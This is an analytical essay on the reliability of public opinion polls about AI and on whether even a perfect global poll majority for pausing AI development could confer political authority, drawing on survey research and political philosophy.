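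Many people who have heard of AI have never used it. In Gallup's median country, 81% had heard of AI but 57% had never used it, which leaves somewhat under 40% who know about it without having tried it. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), about half of respondents felt they did not understand AI. To address this, the researchers explained AI to respondents before asking for their attitudes. Respondents first rated their understanding and then read a definition of AI. They were also randomly assigned one of four subjects (generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general) and given a description of what it does and how it works. This gave them something definite to react to, but it also means that the results describe people who had just read an explanation, which most of the public has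 not.

Few surveys test what people know about AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gave 319 Americans multiple-choice questions before a forum on AI-equipped glasses that Meta held in November 2025. About half (51%) picked the right description of "frontier AI", the term for the most advanced models. Only 38% picked the right description of a hallucination, which is false output that an AI model presents as fact, and 40% picked the right description of how AI models learn. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The participants had agreed to spend time discussing AI, so Americans in general may well know less.

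### Opinions made up on the spot

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, gave the classic evidence that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. It used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

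A simple model shows how few firm opinions that result implies. Suppose that a share *s* of people always take the same side and the rest toss a coin at each interview. Half of the coin-tossers will match their earlier answer by luck, so the share who take the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2.

Setting this equal to 65% gives *s* = 30%. Converse also noticed that on one question, about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their views should have moved further in four years than in two. He concluded that many respondents had expressed non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real opinion behind them.

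Christopher Achen, another political scientist, disputed this in 1975. He argued that vague questions can make people with real opinions answer differently from one interview to the next, because each time they must guess what the interviewer means. Both explanations are plausible for AI, since respondents' opinions and pollsters' terms may be vague. Telling the explanations apart requires interviewing the same people more than once, but the large international surveys draw new samples each time.

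For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975. The act did not exist, so no one could have had a prior opinion about it. About a third gave an opinion, and about two-thirds declined to. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the share giving one fell to a tenth or less. Pollsters can therefore remove most invented answers by adding that question.

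People are more likely to invent an answer to some questions about AI than to others. A translator who has lost half her customers can say whether she worries about her job without knowing how a language model works. But to judge whether governments should license the training of frontier models, she would need some idea of what such a model is, what a licence would require and what it might prevent. About half of the Americans at Meta's forum chose the wrong description of frontier AI. Pollsters who ask about licensing usually add a sentence of explanation, and people who don't know what frontier AI is are mainly reacting to that sentence when they answer.

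Support for regulation in general lies between these two. People who know little about AI can still apply a view they already hold, such as that governments should inspect dangerous products. That view may be sincere and stable, which would explain why majorities favor regulation across so many question wordings.

Answers to questions about institutions that don't exist yet are especially likely to reflect unsettled opinions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on the eighth round of its Global Dialogues, in which 1,041 people from 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI creates. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

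CIP suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. That is plausible, as 56% said they distrusted their government. But few of them are likely to have thought about a global AI fund before, and the word "fund" may have suggested a payment. Asking the same people both questions again a month later would help test CIP's explanation. If distrust explains the answers, most people should answer both questions the same way again.

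### Whether random answers cancel out

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the best-known reply to Converse in *The Rational Public* (1992). They accepted that individuals often answer uncertainly, but argued that if people err in both directions and independently of one another, their errors largely cancel out in a sample of 1,000. The total then reflects the average answer people would give if asked many times. Page and Shapiro examined 1,128 questions that US pollsters had repeated over about half a century. On 58% of them, public opinion had not changed significantly, and where it had changed, it had mostly followed events in ways that made sense. Purely random answers would also give stable totals, but those totals would not follow events.

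In Gallup's test interviews, many people who had heard of AI but never used it gave reasoned answers, according to Lau and Nugroho. One non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. People who have never used AI may therefore still have thought about it. But this evidence comes from only some of the 48 interviews, and Gallup says it will monitor how well non-users understand the questions in the full survey before it draws firm conclusions.

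Even when errors are random, a yes/no question does not recover the true level of support. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents have an opinion and a share *p* of those people support a policy. The others have no opinion, but a share *r* of them say yes anyway. The poll will report

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

Suppose 40% of respondents have an opinion on a policy and 70% of them support it, while the other 60% of respondents choose between support and opposition at random. Reported support is then 58% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50%). Supporters still outnumber opponents, but their lead is 16 points, compared with 40 among respondents who have an opinion. Because the random answers split evenly, they don't change which side is larger, but a claim of an overwhelming mandate also depends on the size of the lead.

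When respondents without an opinion lean the same way, a poll can be wrong even about which side has more support. Suppose that 40% of respondents have an opinion on a policy, and only 40% of them support it, but 60% of the rest say yes because they have seen the same alarming headlines. The poll then reports 52% support (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60%), although most people with an opinion oppose the policy. Interviewing more people would not correct this, because a larger sample reduces only the errors that differ from one person to the next.

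Several things could bias many people's answers to AI polls in the same direction. The September 2026 poll for POLITICO followed a week of prominent warnings, which people in all six countries may have seen. Official promotion of AI in China and Vietnam would push casual answers towards optimism. Political loyalty can also bias answers within a country. When The Washington Post revived a question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act in 1995, it told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. People who knew nothing about the act could then use their party as a guide.

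In Pew Research Center's German results, concern led excitement by 33 points among people who had heard little about AI and by only 11 among those who had heard a lot. If the first group differed from the second only by guessing more, its answers should have been more evenly divided. Part of the difference may reflect age or education rather than ignorance, since older people in 15 countries were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned. But people who know little about AI clearly don't all answer at random, and their answers can't be assumed to cancel out.

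An influence that many people share can inform them rather than mislead them. Most people learn about bridges, vaccines and foreign wars from the news, and a true report about a dangerous AI system should move everyone who reads it in the same direction. Page and Shapiro made a similar point, though they also accepted that false or misleading information can mislead the public as a whole. A poll can show that opinion has moved, but finding out whether people have learned something or been misled would require looking at what they were told.

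### Changes within a year

Pew Research Center asked its question about concern and excitement in the United States and 24 other countries in both 2025 and 2026. Concern rose most in Sweden (nine points), Poland and the Netherlands, and it also rose six points in Hungary and four in Australia. American opinion was fairly stable over the year, although concern is well above its 2021 level. If about a third of people are concerned, the margin of error for a change between two random samples of 1,000 is about four points. Australia's increase is close to what chance could produce, while Sweden's is well beyond it. Most countries are not on Pew's list of increases, which fits Page and Shapiro's picture of a fairly stable public.

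Opinion can shift substantially within particular groups even when national figures are stable. Among Swedes under 35, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 24% to 45% within the year, while among those aged 50 or over it rose from 36% to 43%. Concern also grew among young people in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Young Swedes may have had good reasons to become more concerned, but such a large change in a year shows that their opinions were not settled when Pew first measured them.

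All these figures predate the AI security incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026. Pew Research Center finished its interviews outside the United States on 13 May and its last American survey on 28 June. Gallup interviewed from April to July, so most of its results probably predate the incidents. The POLITICO poll came afterwards, but it had no earlier round with the same questions. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about AI. But worry was already rising in several European countries, so a later increase alone doesn't show that the incidents or the warnings caused it.

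To measure how an event affects opinion, a pollster would have to put the same question to similar samples shortly before and shortly after it. No multi-country survey seems to have done this. The possible size of the effect matters when a claimed mandate rests on a narrow result. British support for a pause was 51% in September. If it moved by nine points, as Swedish concern did in a year, it would fall to 42% or rise to 60%.

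### What people think after learning more

A deliberative poll surveys a sample before and after its members receive balanced information and discuss the issue. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin, who developed the method, has run several such polls on AI with Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the first on generative AI, held over a weekend in October 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Small groups talked by video on a platform that queued speakers and prompted quiet members. The groups then questioned panels of experts with competing views. A control group completed both surveys without taking part.

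A second forum followed in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 887 participants by Meta's count. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, it covered 19 proposals about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has published the share of participants in these forums, and in the forum on AI glasses, who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

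| Year and country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023, Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023, Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023, United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024, Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024, Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024, Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024, India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
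| 2024, South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025, United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Positive views rose after discussion in all ten cases, but the differences between countries did not shrink. In the 2023 and 2024 forums, the gap between the most and least positive countries was 28 points before discussion and 34 points after. This counts against the conclusion an AI company might draw from the rise, that fear of AI comes from ignorance. Americans were also 7.2 points less positive after the 2025 forum than after the 2023 forum (the lab's text gives 9.7, which doesn't match its table). The two forums had different participants and subjects, but two years of news and experience may have outweighed the effect of a few hours of discussion.

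The participants also became stricter about particular uses of AI while becoming more positive about AI in general, so their rising optimism would have been a poor guide to what they wanted done. In the 2025 forum, opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on using AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%.

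Some of the increases in support came mainly from people who had previously had no opinion. The share of participants who didn't know or didn't say whether people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public fell from 10.7% before the discussions to 1.7% afterwards. Support rose by 8.7 points, almost as much as that share fell, while the average rating among those with an opinion hardly changed. This is encouraging for ordinary polls, because the people who formed a view on that question during the forum divided much as the others had, though slightly more in favour. But on the question about glasses that record by themselves, opposition rose by twice as much as the "don't know" share fell, so some people must have changed their minds.

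Participants learned terms more readily than how the technology works. The share who could identify frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a hallucination is rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. Stanford CDDRL likewise reports that participants in the 2024 forum still found technical matters difficult.

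These forums have a serious sampling problem. In 2023 YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, but fewer than one in ten (1,545) took part in the discussions. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, sex and education, and describe them as generalizable to each country's population. Yet 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, while Pew had found three months earlier that about 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Some of the difference arises because the forum question also covered similar chatbots, but people who spend a weekend discussing AI evidently differ from the rest of the population in ways that age and education don't capture.

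Meta also chose the 2023 forum's four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The questions concerned product design, including whether chatbots should reveal that they are not human, remember past conversations or be available for romantic relationships. The forums therefore don't show how an informed public would judge a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

Later deliberative polls have moved somewhat closer to public policy. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, held a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about AI agents in medicine and finance, but open to them if users had to approve each final action. A month earlier, the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* had dealt with an actual law, the Colorado Consumer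 AI Act, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. That act regulates algorithms that make decisions about people, and doesn't cover generative AI. The same method could be used for an event on frontier training in 20 countries, but organizers would need funding and would have to agree on balanced briefing materials with people who dispute most of the facts.

### How representative the Global Dialogues are

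The Global Dialogues run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reach far more countries than the Stanford forums. Each round surveys about 1,000 people in some 60 to 70 countries on a current subject, and participants can give their own reasons and vote on other people's. Unlike a deliberative poll, a round doesn't measure the same opinions before and after a balanced briefing. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* claims that the participants represent the globe, but CIP's article on the eighth round calls the survey a structured dialogue and "not a nationally representative opinion poll". The article says that the participants, recruited through the online research marketplace Prolific, are mostly urban and that 67% are under 35.

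CIP has also tested its own claim. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, writing from CIP, divides the world's population into groups such as Kenyan women in a given age range. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* is its share of the world's population, the index is

1 − ½ × (sum of |*p* − *q*| over all groups).

A sample that matches the population perfectly scores 1. Suppose a world has two countries with 80% and 20% of the population, and a survey takes half its sample from each. The index is 0.7, because 30% of the sample would have to come from the larger country instead of the smaller one to match the population. When Hadfield classified people by country, sex and age together, the first seven Global Dialogues scored between 0.33 and 0.36, which is "poor" on his scale. The eighth scored 0.30, according to the Collective Intelligence Project.

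Those scores are better than they look, because a sample of 1,000 can't fill nearly 2,700 groups in the right proportions. Even an ideal sample of that size would score only 0.79. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study with some 58,000 interviews per round, scores just 0.20 because it covers fewer countries. But weighting the results to match the world's population makes them less precise, because it gives heavy weight to the few people in thinly covered groups. Hadfield estimates that, after weighting, a typical round of the Global Dialogues is about as precise as 189 random interviews, and the World Values Survey about as precise as 5,700.

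A poll with 189 random interviews has a margin of error of about seven points. In the eighth round, 52% of respondents preferred a society that guarantees jobs and 39% preferred one that guarantees an income. The margin of error for that 13-point lead would be between 13 and 14 points, so in a sample of typical quality the lead would be near the limit of what chance alone could plausibly produce.

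Weighting also can't make the participants typical of their groups, a limit that Hadfield acknowledges. More than half of the people in the eighth round used AI every day. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones used generative AI at all in the first quarter of 2026 (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). CIP's finding that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives therefore comes from a sample that is unusually familiar with chatbots.

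The rounds are still useful for learning which arguments people make, because that requires variety more than exact percentages. Some results are stronger because the sample's likely bias would push them in the opposite direction. In the ninth round, with 1,103 people from 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them. If so few people want this in a sample full of daily AI users, support among the rest of the world's population is probably low too.

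## Whether a majority in a poll could confer authority

Suppose a pollster removed every defect described so far. On a single day, everyone on Earth who is old enough to understand the question is asked whether companies should stop training more powerful AI systems until independent scientists have shown that people can control them. The wording is fair, everyone answers sincerely, and 70% say yes. No survey will ever come close to this, but if even a perfect poll would not authorize anyone to stop the companies, better sampling and questions can't turn an ordinary poll into a global mandate.

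### The democratic case for polls

James Bryce, a British writer who studied American democracy in the 1880s, looked forward to a time when the people's view would "become ascertainable at all times", according to the American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946). In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), the pollster George Gallup and Saul Rae announced that that time had arrived. Elections are years apart and combine dozens of issues into a choice between candidates, but a pollster can ask about a single issue and ask again whenever events change.

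The political scientist Sidney Verba (1996) added an argument from equality in *The Citizen as Respondent*. Democracy requires officials to give equal consideration to everyone's needs, and they can't consider needs they never hear about. But most ways of being heard take money, time or skill. In Verba's research, about 90% of Americans with advanced education and professional jobs planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of workers with a high-school education and lower-status jobs. Families on welfare were more than twice as likely as people on Social Security, the public pension scheme, to report serious trouble meeting basic needs, but only a third as likely to have been politically active about their own programme.

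Surveys reach people who would otherwise stay silent and count everyone's answers equally. Verba thought surveys resembled elections, "only better", because interviewers go looking for participants and can ask about many issues. A call-centre worker in Manila who expects to lose her job to an AI company's product cannot send lobbyists to Washington and Brussels, as the company can, but a perfect poll would give her answer the same weight as the chief executive's.

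Polls can also correct people's mistakes about what others think. The social psychologist Floyd Allport argued in *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion* that accurate knowledge of others' opinions is a remedy for "pluralistic ignorance", in which people misjudge how many others share their view. If most people wanted AI development to slow down but each assumed that hardly anyone agreed, few would campaign for it. Publishing the 70% figure would correct that assumption and give them more reason to campaign.

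Together, these arguments make a serious case, but they don't show that a poll majority has authority. A few companies and governments now decide how fast AI develops, and nobody elected the companies. A clear answer from 70% of humanity looks like a far better basis for a decision, but that comparison only counts against the people who decide now. Showing that a company has no right to impose a risk on the world doesn't show who has the right to stop it. Verba himself said that he was "certainly not recommending a government by survey".

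### Answering a question and giving consent

The American philosopher A. John Simmons argues that approval of a political authority is only an attitude, whereas consent to it is a deliberate act by which a person gives someone else a right and takes on an obligation.

On Simmons's account, people can consent by staying silent. Suppose a chairman tells his board that he will move the next meeting to Tuesday unless someone objects. The members who say nothing have consented, because they know he is asking for objections and they have time to object without much trouble. In the perfect poll, people speak clearly, but their answers aren't consent, because nobody has told them that a "yes" will give anyone a right over them or who would receive that right.

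Even a formal vote can fall short of consent. Simmons imagines condemned prisoners who may choose between a firing squad and lethal injection. If they all vote for the firing squad, they have stated how they would prefer to die, but they have not agreed to be executed. Likewise, if poll respondents were asked whether a world AI agency should pause development for two years or five, a large majority could choose two, including many people who want no such agency.

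By Simmons's standard, however, hardly any government has authority either, because few people have consented to the state they live in. Simmons accepts that most states lack legitimacy over most of their citizens. A defender of polls can fairly answer that we learn little about polls in particular from a test that almost every government fails. Other philosophers, including Thomas Christiano, hold that a democratic decision can bind people who never consented, because anyone who overrides it treats their own judgement as worth more than other people's. The perfect poll also counts everyone equally, so perhaps it should bind people for the same reason.

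A majority in a poll wouldn't confer authority, because people show each other this kind of respect by following a procedure they know will settle the matter. Suppose seven of ten colleagues separately mention to Maria that they would like Thai food on Friday. She can suggest a Thai restaurant, but if the group goes for pizza, nobody has gone against a decision. If the ten had agreed to vote at noon and go wherever the majority chose, the same seven preferences would have given the other three a reason to go for Thai food.

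A sincere answer in a poll may also differ from the vote the same person would cast. Someone who knows the result will bind her may think longer about the question or refuse to take part. A respondent may also want a pause but believe her own parliament should decide on it. The 70% who favour a pause therefore may not all want a world majority to settle the question.

### Agendas and accountability

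The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), examined two common ideas of what makes someone a representative. One is that people authorize the representative before she acts, and the other is that she must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin thought both ideas left out what a representative should do, but even a perfect poll supplies neither authorization nor accountability. People who answer it don't choose a representative, and if a president cites a 70% majority to justify closing a laboratory, the respondents can't use the poll to dismiss him, since he doesn't owe his position to it.

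Pitkin also discussed representation by resemblance, as when a map represents a country. A good sample represents a population in this sense, and so does a complete count of its opinions. Both supply accurate information about the population, but neither gives anyone the authority to act on its behalf.

Respondents don't choose the subject of a poll either. For *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education. They found more than 200 asked since the student revolt of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. Pollsters took up the subject once it troubled the government. They often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools and very rarely whether teachers should teach differently. Bourdieu concluded that the questions mostly reflected the concerns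 of people in power, and he advised anyone studying polls to find out who could afford to pay for them.

Verba accepted much of this. Running a survey takes far more resources than answering one, so wealthy interests have more say over when to ask, what to ask and which results to publish. Many of the AI polls in earlier sections had sponsors with a stake in the subject, including campaign groups and technology companies. Even a perfect poll, which would give a farmer in Malawi the same voice on a pause as anyone else, would give her no way to raise an issue she would rather discuss, such as whether AI companies should pay taxes in her country.

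Like poll respondents, voters in elections and referendums rarely write the questions. But they can vote out politicians who ignore a subject, and in Switzerland anyone who collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. A polling organization could similarly let respondents propose questions and then ask everyone the most popular ones. This would largely solve the problem of pollsters setting the agenda.

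Accountability is harder to add. A pollster could repeat the perfect poll every month so that people could change their answers, and support for the pause might fall from 70% to 45%. Everyone would then know that most people no longer wanted it, but whoever was enforcing it could carry on, because no rule would take away their power when support fell. An elected government that loses its majority has to leave office whether or not it thinks the voters are right.

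### Opinion as a sum of separate answers

Some critics of polling doubt that adding up individual answers measures public opinion at all. Herbert Blumer, in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, a talk to sociologists in December 1947, objected that pollsters treat society as a collection of unconnected individuals. In practice, he argued, opinion forms through groups such as unions, companies and farmers' organizations, which differ greatly in influence. A legislator responding to public opinion needs to know who holds a view, how well organized they are and whether they will still care next year, none of which a percentage shows. Blumer made an exception for voting, where people do act as separate individuals of equal weight. That is why polls predict elections well, and he accepted the use of samples to study toothpaste purchases for the same reason.

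Bourdieu made a similar argument more angrily. He thought that a percentage hides a struggle between groups and lets politicians justify their power by claiming that public opinion is on their side, as they once claimed God was. He also doubted that opinions people give in isolation would survive a real conflict. He described an experiment in which ten people compared two pieces of metal of equal length. The researchers then asked nine of them to say that the lengths differed, and the tenth began to doubt what he had seen. Bourdieu argued that in a political crisis people have to choose between groups, and they choose their opinions along with them. Many of the 70% might therefore change sides once their government, union or church takes a position.

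Bourdieu's argument is a good reason not to treat the poll as a forecast, but it is less convincing as an argument about authority. Even if pressure from organized groups would change people's answers, the answers they gave under pressure wouldn't necessarily have a better claim to be obeyed.

Blumer anticipated the defense that polls, like a referendum, count citizens equally. He replied that this was a view about what public opinion *ought* to be, so it couldn't show that polls measure public opinion as it is. His reply is sound as social science, but a claim to a mandate is about whose views ought to count. A company's lobbyists probably have more influence over AI policy than a worker in Manila, and this gives them no better right to decide. Even Blumer allowed that a poll of the whole public could serve as a "corrective supplement" to opinion as organized groups express it.

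The rest of the objection concerns how strongly people feel. Verba found that abortion accounted for 58% of the political activity of Americans most strongly opposed to it, but only 11% of the activity of those most strongly in favour of abortion rights. Officials who listened to activists would hear more from opponents than their numbers justified. Verba did not think this inappropriate, because he believed strong preferences should count for more. In the perfect poll, many of the 70% may only mildly prefer a pause, while the 30% may include patients who are counting on AI to find a treatment for their disease. A pollster could ask how strongly people feel, but someone would still have to decide how many mild preferences outweigh a strong one.

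Elections don't measure strength of feeling either, except by separating voters from non-voters. Bourdieu wrote that an election replaces about 200 sensible questions with a single muddled one, and adds up the answers of people who see politics in completely different terms. If adding up isolated answers were enough to destroy authority, elected governments would have none, so their authority must come from something other than the quality of the information in the vote.

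### What an election confers

In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl attacked the theory of the presidential mandate, which American presidents have used since Andrew Jackson. He also published the argument in 1990 as "Myth of the Presidential Mandate". According to the theory, an election gives the winner legal authority, shows which candidate more voters preferred, and shows that a majority want the winner's policies, so Congress should give way when it disagrees with him. Dahl accepted the first two claims but rejected the third, because people vote for a candidate for many reasons.

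Evidence from American elections gives little support to presidents' claims of a mandate. After the 1980 election, the incoming vice-president announced that Ronald Reagan had won a mandate for peace and prosperity, among other things. Reagan had 50.9% of the vote, and many of his supporters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter. John F. Kennedy, who won less than half of the popular vote in 1960, held that even a one-vote margin would be a mandate. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon won landslides in 1964 and 1972, but the political scientist Stanley Kelley examined surveys from those years and found that no more than 21% of respondents mentioned any one major policy of either winner as a reason to like him or his party.

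Kelley thought that surveys could supply what elections leave out, because researchers can ask voters what they wanted. Dahl noted that elections would then choose a president and surveys would provide information about opinion. A perfect poll would provide that information better than any survey he knew of. It would show that 70% of people want a particular policy, separately from their views of the candidates' personalities. But it would give nobody legal authority, whereas Reagan, with 50.9% of the vote, gained the authority to sign laws and command the armed forces once he was inaugurated.

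Single-issue elections come closer to a policy mandate. In 1832 Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the charter of the Bank of the United States, the bank became the main issue in that year's election, and he won. Even some of his opponents privately saw the result as close to a popular ratification of his policy. The perfect poll resembles that election more than Reagan's. But Jackson was already president and had the veto, so voters were endorsing someone who held the power to act.

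In Dahl's view, an election gives the president and members of Congress the same right to *try* to get their policies adopted by constitutional means. Each may argue that a majority supports a policy and cite a poll as evidence. A senator who quotes the 70% in a debate on an AI bill is using it to persuade people who have the authority to vote on the bill. Dahl objected when a leader claims to be the only voice of the people, because opponents then appear to speak only for narrow interests. A campaign or agency that claimed to act for humanity could likewise describe any parliament that disagreed with it as speaking only for narrow interests.

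### When majorities contradict each other

Even a perfect poll can return a set of answers that nobody could act on. Suppose it asks three questions instead of one, and the world divides into three groups of equal size. Each group's answers make sense if serious risk is the only reason anyone has for wanting a pause.

| A third of the world each | Does AI pose a serious risk? | Would a serious risk justify a pause? | Should there be a pause? |
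|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worried opponents | Yes | No | No |
| Unworried opponents | No | Yes | No |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a third of humanity believes that AI poses a serious risk and that such a risk would justify a pause, and so supports one. Another third also sees a serious risk but opposes a pause, perhaps because they believe it would only help whoever ignored it. The final third would accept a pause if they saw a serious risk, but they see none. Two-thirds then believe that AI poses a serious risk, two-thirds believe that such a risk would justify a pause, and two-thirds oppose a pause. A campaigner could truthfully report the first two results and claim a mandate for a pause that most people oppose.

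The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem arises more generally. When people give yes/no judgements on logically connected questions such as these, no method of combining them can accept every consistent set of individual answers, count everyone equally, apply the same rule to each question and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective answers. A group must therefore give up at least one of these conditions. It can let the majority decide the reasons and then deduce the policy, which leads to a pause here, or it can vote on the policy alone, which does not. Either rule is defensible, but somebody has to choose one, preferably before knowing which side it favours.

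Larger majorities reduce the danger. If a share *s* of people accept each of *k* reasons, the share who accept all of them is at least

1 − *k*(1 − *s*),

or zero if that number is negative. With two reasons and 70% support for each, as few as 40% of people might accept both. A majority for the conclusion is certain only when each reason has more than 75% support. If a pause also required people to believe that governments could enforce it, that would make three reasons, and 70% support for each would guarantee only 10% for all three together. The overlap in a real population would probably be larger, because people who see a danger tend to favour acting on it.

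In the POLITICO poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If another survey found that 63% agreed such a risk would justify a pause, as few as 26% of people might accept both statements. AI polls often ask about risk, so this possibility matters for real campaigns.

A pollster can avoid the contradiction by asking only about the pause, but then the result doesn't include people's reasons, which whoever carried out the policy would need. Half of the 70% might want a pause because they fear losing control of AI, and the other half because they fear for their jobs. If scientists solved the control problem after three years, the first half would have what they wanted, but the second would be as worried as before. No one could tell from their "yes" answers whether the pause should end.

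### Who counts in a global majority

A poll's result can depend heavily on whom the pollster chooses to include. George Gallup wanted to predict elections, so in his early polls he sampled groups in proportion to the votes they usually cast. This was sensible for forecasting, but it reproduced the electorate's exclusions in his samples. Women made up half of American adults in 1940 but only 33% of the people in a Gallup poll that December. African Americans made up 9% of the population and 3% of the sample, in part because many Southern states kept them from voting.

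In philosophy, the boundary problem is the question of who should have a vote. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone whom a law binds. Robert Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that national electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. States now affect people far away and also claim to bind them, for instance by making it a crime for foreigners abroad to counterfeit the state's currency or plan terrorism. He concludes that some of these people should have a vote.

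An earlier article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007), made the more radical proposal of including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which in principle gives almost everybody a vote on almost everything. The proposal was meant to avoid a circularity, since whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. Philosophers still disagree about whether being possibly affected is enough. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) includes, among the questions any full version of the principle has to answer, whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone's interests.

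The case for a worldwide vote is strongest when a danger threatens all of humanity. If an AI system could escape control and kill everyone, then everyone has a stake in whether a company builds it. Even a perfect poll would leave out young children and people not yet born, who can't answer but would lose the most years of life. The case for a world majority is much weaker for most other questions about AI. For example, people in Norway have little claim to decide whether Kenyan hospitals should use AI to read X-rays.

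Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to make it. In an example she borrows from Robert Nozick, a rejected suitor may be deeply affected by a woman's decision to marry someone else, but he has no vote on it. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide. A person choosing whom to marry should be considerate of the people she turns down, and a small committee that hires a lecturer should consider the rest of the department. On this view, even a perfect poll could oblige a government to take the world's fears about AI seriously without giving the world a right to overrule that government.

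Goodin himself also points out that the all-affected and all-subjected principles settle only who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting. A separate argument has to establish which matters those are. Someone who thinks all of humanity is the right electorate for a decision on superintelligence still has to show that a vote is the right way to make it.

A majority must also have some claim on the people who disagree, who number roughly two billion in the perfect poll. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who form a political community agree to follow its majority, since otherwise it could never act. That may justify majority rule within a country, if one accepts that its people have agreed to it, but the world's population has never formed such a community. The United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading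 AI systems, have a little over a fifth of the world's people. Even if everyone in both countries voted against the pause, total support could still reach 70% if about nine in ten people elsewhere voted for it. International law gives such a majority little authority, because a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't accepted it.

Supporters of a pause can reply that no state has a right to endanger everyone else. A man may stop his neighbour from burning rubbish against his wooden house, whatever the neighbour thinks. If training a certain AI system were that dangerous, other countries might well be entitled to stop it. But their right would then depend on whether the system was in fact that dangerous, not on whether 30% or 70% of people thought so.

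### What a referendum adds

A referendum has more authority than a poll mainly because of the rules around it, rather than its higher turnout. In 2011, British voters decided whether to change the system for electing members of Parliament. The law that set up the referendum required a minister to bring the new system into force if "yes" won, but 68% voted "no". In 2016, 52% voted to leave the European Union. The law for that referendum didn't specify what would follow, although the government had promised in a leaflet to implement the result. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that ministers needed a further act of Parliament before they could begin the withdrawal.

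| | Perfect global poll | UK referendum, 2016 | UK referendum, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The pollster | Parliament | Parliament |
| Notice that the result will bind | None | A promise by the government | A duty in law |
| Who must act on it | Nobody | The government | A minister |
| How voters can remove them | No way | A general election | A general election |

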